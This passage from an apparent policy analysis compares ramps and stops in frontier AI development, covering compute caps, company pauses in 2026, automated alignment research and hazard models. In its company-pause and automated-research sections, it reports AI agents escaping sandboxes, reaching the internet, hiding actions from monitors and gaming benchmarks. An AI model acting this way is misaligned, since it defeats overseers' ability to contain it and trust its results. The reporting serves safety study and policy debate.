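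A reader of the scenario who favoured Plan S gave a different reason for a long halt. He wanted to break the momentum of the AI companies, so that people would come to see training a new model as dangerous and as something that needs a very strong consensus. He thought this would take several years, whereas Plan A opens with a pause of about one year. If he is right, the length of a halt matters even when researchers learn little during it. There is little evidence either way, and the companies might spend those years lobbying for an early end.

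The Compute Pause Button would give governments the means to stop without committing them to do so. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide system that could block dangerous training runs by restricting access to computing power. It concentrates on training because large runs depend on computing infrastructure that remains mostly unregulated. The project grew out of PauseAI, a campaign group that wants a pause now. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* argues that people who consider a pause premature should still want the button built, in case development goes too fast.

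That reasoning resembles the AI employees' statement of July 2026. But supporters of a pause button still have to decide what it would stop. PauseAI defines a pause as an international ban on creating superintelligent AI. Taken literally, that ban would let developers keep improving models up to the point of superintelligence, while MIRI's caps would block large new models well before then.

### Where the freed chips go

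A stop also needs rules for the chips that companies no longer use for training. The simplest version is the temporary pause that the AI Futures Project lists as its first option, which requires every chip to serve outside customers or sit idle.

This rule stops the company's own safety experiments along with everything else. A company with a million chips would have none for safety research, compared with 250,000 under the project's later rule on compute shares, which permits some capability research. The stop could therefore leave less computing for safety than the ramp. Outside researchers could still pay to use the models, but customers usually cannot look inside a model to study how it works.

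The second version sends some or all of the freed computing to safety research. The AI Futures Project thinks this would be desirable because some safety research needs a great deal of computing, either for experiments or to monitor models while they run. But safety research is as hard to separate from capability research under a stop as it is under a ramp. Any capability gain it produces also matters more under a stop, which forbids such gains, than under a ramp, where it adds a little to progress that the rule already permits.

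The project suggests publication as the main safeguard but considers one alternative competitive. Under that alternative, auditors would confirm that the computing power went to safety research and estimate how much any resulting insights would improve the company's frontier models. The regulator would then adjust the safety share based on that estimate. Companies could also donate the computing power to outside safety non-profits. That would reduce the temptation to disguise capability research as safety research, but the non-profits might not have access to the newest models, which are often most worth studying.

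The customers-only version may work for a halt at short notice, but it would be a poor rule for a stop of several years. If the purpose is to solve alignment before capability rises again, most of the benefit depends on giving researchers something to work with.

### How capability can rise during a freeze

Freezing a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, does not stop the model from accomplishing more. Its users can give it better instructions, more time for each answer, or software that lets it search files, run code and check its own work. Developers can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further, or apply an idea that someone else has published. The table compares how three kinds of stop treat these ways of improving a model.

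| Route to more capability | Cap on training compute alone | MIRI's draft | All compute to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a larger model | Blocked above the cap | Blocked above 10²⁴ FLOP | Blocked |
| Fine-tuning an existing model | Possible up to the cap | Blocked above 10²³ FLOP | Blocked |
| More computing per answer | Possible | Possible | Possible for customers |
| Better prompts and tools | Possible | Possible, with tests to track progress | Possible |
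| New training algorithms | Possible | Prohibited if they advance general capability | Companies have no chips to test them on |

Using more computing per answer may be the hardest of these to prevent, because it looks the same as ordinary use. IOL's *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (2024), a Reuters report on OpenAI's o1 model, gives an early example. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds per hand improved its play as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker is a narrow game that suits this kind of search unusually well, so the same ratio is unlikely to hold for scientific research. But OpenAI applied the general method to mathematics and coding in o1, and developers have relied on it since.

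A stop could even speed this up, because companies could use the chips freed from training to let existing models work longer on hard problems. If factories keep producing chips, as they could under MIRI's draft, the computing available for each answer grows every year. The cost limits how many people can afford such answers, but a company might pay it for help with a few important research questions.

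Fine-tuning is easier to limit because it changes the weights. MIRI's ceiling of 10²³ FLOP, about 3% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, leaves room to adapt a model to a new use but is meant to rule out large changes. A regulator would have to count successive runs on the same model together, or a developer could split one large run into many small ones. It would also have to lower the ceiling if someone discovered a much more efficient fine-tuning method.

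The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models leaves out prompting, because a prompt doesn't change a model's weights. Yet Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a new prompting method could make an old model perform much better on an important test. They would have the international body track such gains, and say the research ban should cover advances in the algorithms that run models as well as those that train them. A government could plausibly stop companies from publishing such advances, but it could hardly stop millions of users from discovering that a model does better work when they divide a task differently.

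The overall effect of these leaks is uncertain. In the forum discussion *Is pausing AI possible*, one contributor guessed that a strictly enforced compute cap would slow development by a factor of two to four, and said that calling this a pause was misleading. Simple arithmetic makes the lower figure plausible. If training compute normally grew fourfold each year while algorithms became three times as efficient, effective compute would grow twelvefold in a year. With training compute frozen, better algorithms alone would take about two years and three months to produce the same gain. Progress would be slower if researchers lacked chips for their experiments, and faster if AI systems became much better at finding new algorithms.

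The guess is about a cap on computing alone, so it supports the MIRI team's case for restricting research more than it undermines the idea of a stop. Once AI systems can do the research, a stop would also have to limit what they work on. The AI Futures Project mentions an extreme version of its lag rule, in which no AI may assist AI research. Combined with a freeze on training, this ban would break the feedback loop while leaving the models available for other work. The ban would be at least as hard to police as the lag itself.

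### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work in 2026. OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. This nearly interrupted automated AI research, which depends on models running code. But OpenAI restored a limited way for models to run code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed its other research jobs one at a time.

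It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI did not say that it had halted pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks, until August 28 according to the company's later account. Meanwhile, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI wrote in September that the pause "did not halt all research".

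Some of the effort did go to safety. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work into the newly secured environments first, while many jobs involving Astra waited. It also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would use computing equal to about 20% of the inference being monitored. Because monitoring will continually use this much computing, it may slow capability research for longer than the pause did.

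The September pause was broader but shorter. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. NDTV dates the incident to September 2, but OpenAI's count of 11 days puts the start of the pause at September 20.

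OpenAI's pause on frontier model training ended on October 1. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that some agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found ways to communicate across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut frontier training off from the internet, and resumed both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It gave the fairly modest assurance that it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

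Outsiders could check very little of this. OpenAI announced on October 23 that training had resumed more than three weeks earlier. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported several weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

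Anthropic's pause that summer was narrower. In an August 31 post, the company said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. The pause did not cover the rest of its training.

These pauses were partial because the companies were trying to repair particular failures of security and oversight. They stopped the work that seemed most likely to cause another incident and continued the rest, including the products that fund it. The pauses were temporary for the same reason. Once OpenAI judged its repairs good enough, it had no reason of its own to wait longer. It reported that the August measures had been very costly and had delayed its frontier research, and its competitors did not have to share those costs or delays. The MIRI team estimates that if the whole United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese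 company would catch up in about six months. A single American company that stopped alone would probably lose its lead sooner, because it also has American rivals.

The episodes show that a leading developer can interrupt its most advanced training at short notice and survive. They reveal little about how it would behave in a stop lasting years, when its investors could not expect training to resume within weeks. OpenAI said that it would act unilaterally until the field agreed on shared safety standards. A scheme from three years earlier, *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), would have spread the burden among developers. Whenever evaluators found dangerous capabilities in one developer's model, other developers would be told and would pause related work too. Each would resume only after meeting set safety thresholds.

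## Which gets more useful safety research out of AI systems?

Safety researchers would get better AI assistants over time under a ramp, while under a stop they would keep the assistants they have, though possibly many more of them. One of the planners of *AI 2040* prefers Plan A to Plan S partly for this reason. He argues that an agreement provides a limited amount of time, so developers should let capability rise during that time as long as they can be highly confident that it is safe. They would then get more work out of their AI systems, and researchers could study systems closer to the ones that might be able to take over. If the agreement collapsed after three years, Plan A would already have produced a lot of alignment research, along with AI tools that help people reason and make decisions, whereas Plan S would have got much less work out of AI systems in the same period.

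In the planner's argument, AI systems are both researchers and objects of study. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes these roles as separate reasons to think that safety research depends on progress at the frontier. A stronger model can contribute more as a researcher, and results from a weak model may not hold for a strong one. After a stop, a frozen model can keep doing safety research for years, but nobody can learn from studying it exactly how its more capable successors will behave.

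Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if a race doubles the pace of development, each model is in use for half as long before its successor replaces it, so people get less safety research out of models at every level of capability. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, similarly argues that automating alignment research matters a great deal because human researchers are too scarce and too slow, but that AI systems doing this work need time too. Both arguments support slowing down and are compatible with either a ramp or a stop.

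### Would better models help with the hard part?

Several readers of *AI 2040* disagreed with the planner. One thought that AI isn't good, and won't soon be good, at the things that limit alignment research, especially the exceptional work that would bring a solution much closer. On that view, a better assistant would speed up the coding but not the hard part. Another reader doubted that tools for public reasoning depend on better AI. Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to misleading posts, didn't need language models.

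The forum post *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* says that researchers may need more advanced AI to make further progress on alignment. It proposes slowing development so that as much progress as was made in 2025 would take five to ten years. A commenter replied that hardly anyone has worked on theoretical alignment, and that governments could lift a pause if researchers need better models after all. This is a good reason to try the stop first, since a government can turn a stop into a ramp but cannot easily get rid of a dangerous model that many people already have. But if an agreement lasts five years and researchers take three to discover that current models aren't good enough, only two remain for the ramp.

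Existing models would leave researchers plenty to do. The 2023 essay *We're not ready* argued that researchers could learn a huge amount about alignment by studying the best models of the time. But Amodei now considers the models of 2023 too weak to have taught researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. People may one day say the same about today's models, but these have escaped from test environments and broken into other companies' computers, so researchers at least have serious failures to investigate.

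### Copies, speed, quality and time

Besides the number, speed and quality of the AI systems, the amount of research they do depends on how many months they have.

Running an AI system faster can shorten a project more than running extra copies of it. If a project would take a person two years because each step depends on the one before, a hundred copies working at human speed could not finish it in about a week, but one copy working 100 times as fast could, provided it never had to wait for an experiment.

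In an 80,000 Hours interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo said a decade would probably not be enough for humans alone to solve alignment. He thought a billion aligned AI researchers, as good as human ones and thinking 100 times as fast, could plausibly do it in a few years. They would do as much thinking as 100 billion people in the same time, so if they would still need years, each additional researcher must contribute very little.

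Research output probably grows more slowly than the number of AI workers, because copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas, they compete for the same chips to run experiments, and some steps can't start until others finish. Economists measure this effect with an elasticity, which is the percentage increase in output from a 1% increase in workers. With an elasticity of 0.5, output grows with the square root of the number of workers, so four times as many workers produce only twice as much research.

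If a stop freezes a model for three years while the world's computing power keeps doubling every six months, the six doublings will provide enough chips to run 64 times as many copies by the end. With an elasticity of 0.5, those copies would then produce eight times as much research per month as at the start. Output would average about 3.4 times the initial rate over the three years, so the freeze would yield roughly as much research as ten years with the original number of copies.

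If the stop also freezes the supply of chips, this gain disappears and three years produce three years' worth of research. Engineers might still find ways to run more copies of the AI on the same chips, unless the agreement bans that research too, as MIRI's draft would.

### How much better must the ramp's models be?

The ramp's advantage is better models, and they may not need to be much better. The table shows how good they would have to be after three years for the ramp to match the stop's monthly output. It again assumes an elasticity of 0.5, and it assumes that the share of chips used for safety research and the computing needed per copy are the same under both regimes.

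| Chips under the stop | Chips under the ramp | Quality the ramp needs to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Grow 64-fold | Grow 64-fold | The same as the frozen model |
| Grow 64-fold | Stay fixed | 8 times the frozen model |
| Stay fixed | Grow 64-fold | One-eighth of the frozen model |
| Stay fixed | Stay fixed | The same as the frozen model |

Much therefore depends on the chip supply, which governments can decide separately from the choice between a ramp and a stop. Plan A lets computing power grow, so it would produce much more useful safety research than a stop that froze chip production, but its advantage would be smaller over a stop that let chip factories keep running. A ramp with a tight limit on chips, like Plan A*, might produce less safety research than a frozen model with 64 times as many copies.

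In practice, a stop could give safety research more chips than a ramp would. In the AI Futures Project's example, a ramp gives 25% of compute to safety research and 5% to capability research. A stop could give all 30% to safety. At an elasticity of 0.5, those 20% more chips would produce about 10% more research. The ramp would need models about 10% better to match that. Newer models may also need more compute to run. If a new model needs four times as much compute per copy, the same chips can run only a quarter as many copies, and at the same elasticity its work has to be twice as good to make up for it.

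Those figures assume that the chips freed by a stop would go to safety research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that this would happen without a rule. In the week after the company put its Astra model under tighter security in August, the computing used for reinforcement-learning work on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but growth in work on other models offset about 85% of that drop.

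Treating quality as a multiplier also hides the difference between problems a model sometimes solves and problems it cannot solve at all. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 64 attempts have a 73% chance of producing at least one solution. If the model cannot solve the problem, more copies don't help. Even when some attempts succeed, someone has to find the good answers among the failures. At that 2% success rate, a reviewer who accepts every good answer and 5% of the bad ones would accept, on average, about five bad answers for every two good ones. Large numbers of copies are therefore most useful for problems where people can reliably check the answers.

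### Where AI researchers succeed

Two experiments published in 2026 show how much this matters. Both used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as the main researcher but had very different results.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave the model problems with clear scores. They chose ten known failures, including deception, complying with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. For each failure, five AI agents spent up to 48 hours trying to improve a small open model of two to seven billion parameters. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, write the code and train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on several benchmarks, and the agents shared what they had learned.

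The program scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. It averaged the results across benchmarks in a way that gave a method zero overall if any benchmark score did not improve. Chen and colleagues also used a benchmark that the agents never saw, to check that the methods had changed the models' behaviour more generally. The top method improved on the original model on that benchmark for all ten failures. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

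Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. These researchers had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to pass the human ideas. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

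Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the AI result was the best of about 150 attempts. The total costs were also closer than the hourly rates. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a human researcher cost $150, but five agents running for 48 hours cost $960, excluding the chips for their experiments, compared with $1,200 for a researcher's eight-hour day.

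There were also signs of diminishing returns. Extra agents mostly explored variations of the same idea, although sharing their results seemed to help. On sycophancy, 98% of the AI methods had the target model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, following one earlier paper. On power seeking, 95% used variants of another standard technique. Starting some runs from a human idea made no difference.

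The fixes may also have weakened the model in ways that the tests were too small to measure. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. But the score for following instructions still fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. With only 200 questions, the check could not reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

Supporters of a ramp hope that each model can help align a slightly stronger one, and another trial tested this with Claude Sonnet 5 and an early version of Opus 4.8. The early version was slightly more capable than Sonnet by one broad index and had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best one raised the early version's score on a simulated audit of its behaviour to 65%, compared with 72% for the finished Opus 4.8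 after Anthropic's full training. But Sonnet was optimising for this audit, which may have inflated the result. The two models were also nearly equal in capability, so the trial shows little about whether a model could align a much more capable one.

Anthropic's *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy and political bias in other models with very little human help. This is fairly strong evidence that AI could still do useful safety work after a stop, since the agents that found these fixes already exist.

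### Where they still need people

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, neither of which came with a score to optimise. Human researchers had submitted both papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for running AI models and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original paper then reviewed the agent's write-up.

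Both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and run hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. They had proposed hypotheses similar to the authors' early ideas. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and presented the failures as findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

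More computing would probably not have helped, since both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They also used criticism poorly. Over 15 rounds of revision, AI reviewers working for the agents never recommended acceptance and pointed out many of the weaknesses the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have reconsidered the whole approach.

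Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers might have been harsher than a conference reviewer because they knew an AI had written the papers and had their own approach to the question. When one experiment was repeated with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software for running agents, nearly all the same failures recurred, so the problem was not limited to one model. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Opus 5, and those tests would show more directly whether research judgement improves as capability rises.

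The contrast between the experiments supports part of the reply to the planner. The model that beat experienced researchers at improving known scores could not tell which results were worth publishing. If alignment mostly requires that kind of judgement, 64 times as many copies of Opus 4.8 would not solve it. But the contrast also supports the ramp if better models have better judgement, because nothing else in the calculation would make up for the lack of it. One repeat with a different model is too little evidence to tell whether judgement will improve.

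OpenAI's figures show a similar division of labour inside a company. By mid-August 2026, AI agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday its human staff worked, up from less than one before June. But over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little of the high-level planning. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and they cover all of its AI research, so they don't show how much useful safety work the agents did.

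Human supervision could limit the gains from extra copies more than an elasticity of 0.5 suggests. A person who spends 15 minutes guiding and checking each half-day task can handle 32 tasks in an eight-hour day. If the company runs 64 times as many agents on such tasks, it needs 64 times as many supervisors. A stop would give it time to train some of those people, while a ramp might produce models that need less help, so the same staff could direct more of them.

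Teams of agents may also need closer supervision than the same agents working alone. Anthropic found that groups of agents working towards a common goal produce more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents. Chen and colleagues found that agents had cheated on 39 of their 1,601 methods. In 26 of these cases, an agent reran the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Others copied the format of a benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden plan, but none of these reached the top three. The monitors did well here, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid them.

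### Can people trust the results?

Chen and colleagues chose problems that a benchmark could score because people's judgement of alignment research is unreliable. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why unreliable judgement could be dangerous even if the AI systems doing the research are honest. In the kind of programme they describe, people and AI systems study the next model and combine the evidence into an estimate of the probability that it is secretly pursuing its own goal. This estimate could look convincing but be badly wrong.

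Safety research is difficult partly because nobody can safely test whether a powerful model would cause a catastrophe if given the chance. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, then judge what the results imply about the real system, with no known answer to check that judgement against. In capability research, by contrast, a developer can usually train a model, measure its performance and try again.

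The researchers must then combine many results, which is hard because different tests may share the same flaw. Suppose each of three tests would miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. All three would miss it only once in a thousand cases if their errors are independent, but once in ten if a shared mistaken assumption causes every miss. Researchers who wrongly assumed independence would therefore underestimate the risk of a miss by a factor of 100, even if each test was reported accurately.

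Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect those made by AI to be harder to find. Developers train models on human approval, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people overlook. Models can also make mistakes that no human colleague would think to look for, such as giving a test for deception a file name that reveals its purpose to the model taking it. And because copies of one model share the same training, a thousand of them checking a result provide much less confirmation than a thousand independent reviewers would.

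In one of the papers from Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agent tested a few possible signals from inside a model, found none that worked and concluded that no such signal existed. The human reviewer called this "a huge leap". It would be the same mistake to declare a model honest because a few tests for deception found nothing. The reviewer caught the error easily, but he had spent months on the same question. Few reviewers of a large body of AI-written research would know every part of it that well.

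The AI reviewers repeatedly rejected both bad papers, which is somewhat encouraging. But the experiment included no good papers, so it cannot show whether these reviewers recognise good research or just reject everything.

Checking AI systems' research will probably get harder as the models become more capable. They can design more elaborate experiments and may eventually rely on arguments that no person can follow, and a stronger misaligned model has more ways to hide its aims. This reduces the benefit of a ramp. If a new model produces four times as much good research, but the share that people can confirm falls from 80% to 20%, people have no more research they can rely on than before.

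*Can we safely automate alignment research?* is more optimistic about much of this work. It argues that empirical alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Conceptual research is harder to check, but automated empirical researchers could help by doing a huge amount of testing. Bowkis and colleagues agree that science has corrected many errors over time, but point out that it did so through repeated trial and failure. If a mistaken assessment leads a developer to release a dangerous model, there may be no chance to correct it.

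They see two ways to improve AI's performance on work that people cannot judge well. Developers could train models on similar work that is easier to check and hope that the skill carries over. Or they could split a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can evaluate, perhaps by having AI systems argue opposite sides. They doubt that current versions of the second approach can handle pieces of evidence that share the same errors. Research on either approach could continue during a stop, using existing models.

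The lack of safe feedback could also make alignment research fall behind capability research, even if AI speeds up both. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* treats this as the central question for automated research. A ramp can deal with the imbalance only if each step waits until people have checked enough of the safety work, however long that takes. A stop makes it easier to keep waiting, and gives people time to find mistakes before anyone uses the research to justify a more powerful model. But some mistakes will be about how stronger models behave, and researchers might not find those even after decades of studying a frozen model.

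## Which lowers the risk of catastrophe more?

Extra time makes catastrophe less likely only if it reduces the dangers that AI development creates. Operating a powerful model is dangerous because every month of use gives it another chance to escape control. Economists who study the pace of AI call this danger "state hazard". They use "step hazard" for the danger of advancing to a stronger model, whose properties nobody knows until it exists. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in 2014.

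Hazard here means the monthly rate of catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. State hazard builds up over the months that people operate models of a given capability, while step hazard builds up as developers gain capability, however long that takes.

Suppose developers reach expert-level AI in ten steps. Each step adds 0.02 to the cumulative hazard, and each month of running the models adds 0.01. The steps add 0.20 however long development takes. The months add 0.18 if it takes 18 months and 0.36 if it takes 36, so the totals are 0.38 and 0.56. A cumulative hazard of *H* means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*), so the risk is 32% at the faster pace and 43% at the slower one. Slowing down raises the risk in this example because nothing gets safer in the meantime. Ramps and stops both depend on people using the extra time to reduce the hazards.

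A permanent stop would end step hazard (the risk from each new advance) but not state hazard (the risk from remaining at a given level of technology). *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) argues more broadly that standing still isn't safe if any risky technology already exists, and that faster growth can lower the total risk by bringing forward protective technology and the wealth to pay for it. The 2024 version adds that acceleration shortens the time people spend at each level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may be high.

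Their argument is about technology in general, and the 2024 version assumes that acceleration affects all sectors equally. A stop on AI capability would be different if safety research continued, because protective technology could then advance while dangerous technology did not. But the argument counts against a stop that also halts safety research, such as one that requires every chip to be used for serving customers.

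### A model of the climb

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, included both hazards in a model of the takeoff in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (November 2026). In the model, capability, *F*, runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. At full speed, a company gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Its total compute doubles every six months, and better models speed up its research.

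The hazard at any moment is:

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) · d*F*/d*t*] · e^(−*S*)

- ***h*(*F*)** is the state hazard. It is the monthly danger of operating a model of capability *F*, before any safety research.
- ***k*(*F*) · d*F*/d*t*** is the step hazard. *k*(*F*) is the danger per unit of capability gained, and d*F*/d*t* is the pace at which capability rises.
- **e^(−*S*)** is the protection from safety knowledge, *S*. It multiplies both hazards, and each addition of 0.69 to *S* halves them.

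If the company halves its pace, the step hazard per month halves but lasts twice as long, so its total stays the same. The total state hazard doubles because the company spends twice as long at every level. Slowing down therefore lowers the total risk only if *S* grows during the extra months, which shrinks both hazards. A stop reduces d*F*/d*t* to zero, so only the state hazard of the existing model remains, and it declines as researchers learn.

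Gan assumes that whatever researchers learn about safety from today's model also protects people from every later one. More compute speeds up this learning, but with diminishing returns. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, because a company learns from watching its models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute that goes to safety research. If that share rises twentyfold, from 5% to 100%, researchers learn only 2.74 times as fast.

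At full speed, the climb takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe (an irreversible loss of human control), equivalent to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. State and step hazard contribute equally. Three-quarters of the total comes in the upper half of the capability range, which developers cross in the last three months. By the end, the hazard is 1.20 per month, and one month at that rate would carry a risk of about 70%.

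### What a 12-month pause does

Suppose the company pauses for 12 months at the Automated Coder, keeps 5% of its compute on safety research, and then climbs at full speed. The pause adds 1.03 to *S*, which multiplies the hazard of the entire climb by 0.356, reducing the cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. Waiting adds only 0.018 to the hazard, because the first model is not very dangerous yet. The total is 0.511, so the risk falls from 75% to 40%.

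This 40% is an input to the model. Like the 75%, it comes from the AI Futures Project's illustration of a risk ceiling. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause would achieve the same reduction, then calculated that a month of ordinary safety research would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. He calls this rate the fitted productivity of safety research.

Nobody has measured the real figure. If the project had guessed 60% instead of 40%, the same calculation would have given about 3.6% per month, less than half the speed. The experiments with automated alignment researchers don't provide the real figure either, because they measured scores on particular tests, not the chance of losing control.

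Under the same formula, a longer stop, like the opening halt of Plan S, might reduce the total risk to roughly 8% after three years and 3% after five. This assumes that researchers keep removing 8.3% of the remaining hazard every month, even after years of studying the same model. If they stopped learning anything useful after two years, a longer stop would leave the risk at about 18% or slightly higher.

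A permanent stop would carry a total risk of less than 3% if safety research continued at the fitted productivity. If safety research achieved nothing, operating the first model for 30 years would carry a 57% risk. Neither figure includes other dangers, such as nuclear war, that more capable AI might reduce or worsen.

### The time needed to meet a risk ceiling

Gan sets the risk ceiling at about 1.6% per month for each of three companies, or 0.0492 per month in total. Before any safety research, the most capable model in the climb has a state hazard of 2.82 per month, about 57 times the ceiling. Researchers must therefore cut the hazard 57-fold before anyone may operate that model, which requires *S* to reach ln 57, or about 4.05.

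At the fitted productivity, ordinary safety research adds 0.086 to *S* each month. With every chip on safety research, it adds 2.74 times as much, or 0.236. At that rate, adding 4.05 to *S* would take at least 17.2 months. A real company would need longer, because it could not make its models more capable while all its chips were doing safety research.

The regulator may also have a deadline. Gan allows each capability milestone to arrive no more than 12 months late, to stay within the year that China would need to catch up, so the whole climb can last at most 30 months. Since 17.2 months is about 57% of 30, no plan can satisfy both the ceiling and the deadline if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the fitted value. Neither a ramp nor a stop can avoid this limit, because the researchers need a certain amount of knowledge and can't produce it any faster.

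An international agreement would relax the limit by allowing more delay. With five extra years instead of one, the climb could last 78 months, and the minimum productivity would fall from 57% to 22% of the fitted value. Getting China to agree could therefore matter more than choosing between a ramp and a stop.

### Learn, then replay

Gan proposes a schedule that comes close to this theoretical minimum. For 12 months, the company gives all its compute to safety research and keeps capability at the Automated Coder level. It then follows the original full-speed climb, a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only 12.5% of the total at the start of the climb to match the original pace, which leaves 87.5% for safety research.

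This "learn-then-replay" schedule stays below the ceiling if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the fitted value. The risk of catastrophe is 8% at exactly 69% and 2% at the fitted value. If productivity is between 57% and 69% of the fitted value, his results don't show whether some other schedule could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

This level of safety leaves customers without service for 30 months, and they lose about 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator could be confident that productivity was at least the fitted value, a shorter interruption would be enough. The company would spend 7.5 months on safety research alone, then divide its compute during the climb into 21% for capability, 40% for safety and 39% for customers. Customers would lose 4.1% of the five-year value, but about half of the value over the first two years,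 and the remaining risk of catastrophe would be 8%.

Learn-then-replay is a short full stop followed by a rapid rise in capability. Developers still cross the upper half of the capability range in three months, so evaluators would have little time to examine each AI model before the next. In this risk model, that speed does not increase the total step hazard, and evaluators never discover that an AI model is worse than expected. The low risk is a good argument for doing a lot of safety research early, but it is weak evidence about whether developers can do without the checks that a ramp provides.

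The schedule also depends on early research remaining useful. If half of the knowledge lost its value by the end of the ramp, safety research would have to be 7% more productive than the fitted value for the schedule to meet the ceiling. Several researchers who prefer a ramp worry that early research will lose its value.

### Comparing six rules

Gan also compares six simpler rules. He sets five of them so that the longest delay to any milestone is a year. The sixth takes compute from customers for safety research and causes no delay. The table gives the risk of catastrophe under each rule. For the reduced productivities, he rescales the hazards so that full speed always carries a 75% risk.

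| Rule | Fitted productivity | A quarter of it | Safety research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute shares, with 25% for safety and 7.7% for capability at the fitted productivity | 16% | 60% | 80% |
| 12-month pause, with freed compute going to safety | 20% | 54% | 70% |
| More safety compute, with no slowdown | 46% | 68% | 75% |
| 12-month pause, with all compute going to customers | 63% | 69% | 71% |
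| Risk ceiling, which the company meets by slowing down | 65% | Over 99% | Company cannot finish the climb |
| Lag on the models used for research | 68% | 87% | 92% |

Compute shares, a kind of ramp, lower the risk about as much as a pause that sends the freed compute to safety. The ramp does slightly better when safety research has the fitted productivity, and the pause does better when it is weak. If safety research achieves nothing, the ramp raises the risk because the company spends longer at every capability level. The pause still lowers the risk slightly, because compute accumulates in the meantime and the company later crosses the most dangerous levels faster. This benefit is hardly reassuring, since it relies on the kind of rapid catch-up that many people fear.

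How the chips are used makes a much bigger difference. A 12-month pause leaves a 63% risk if all the compute goes to customers, but 20% if the freed compute goes to safety research. Even with no slowdown, moving compute from customers to safety research lowers the risk to 46%.

A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), lets us separate the effect of safety compute from the effect of choosing a ramp or a stop. The next table combines three figures from the main model with the companion paper's result for a ramp with little safety research. Every plan takes 30 months.

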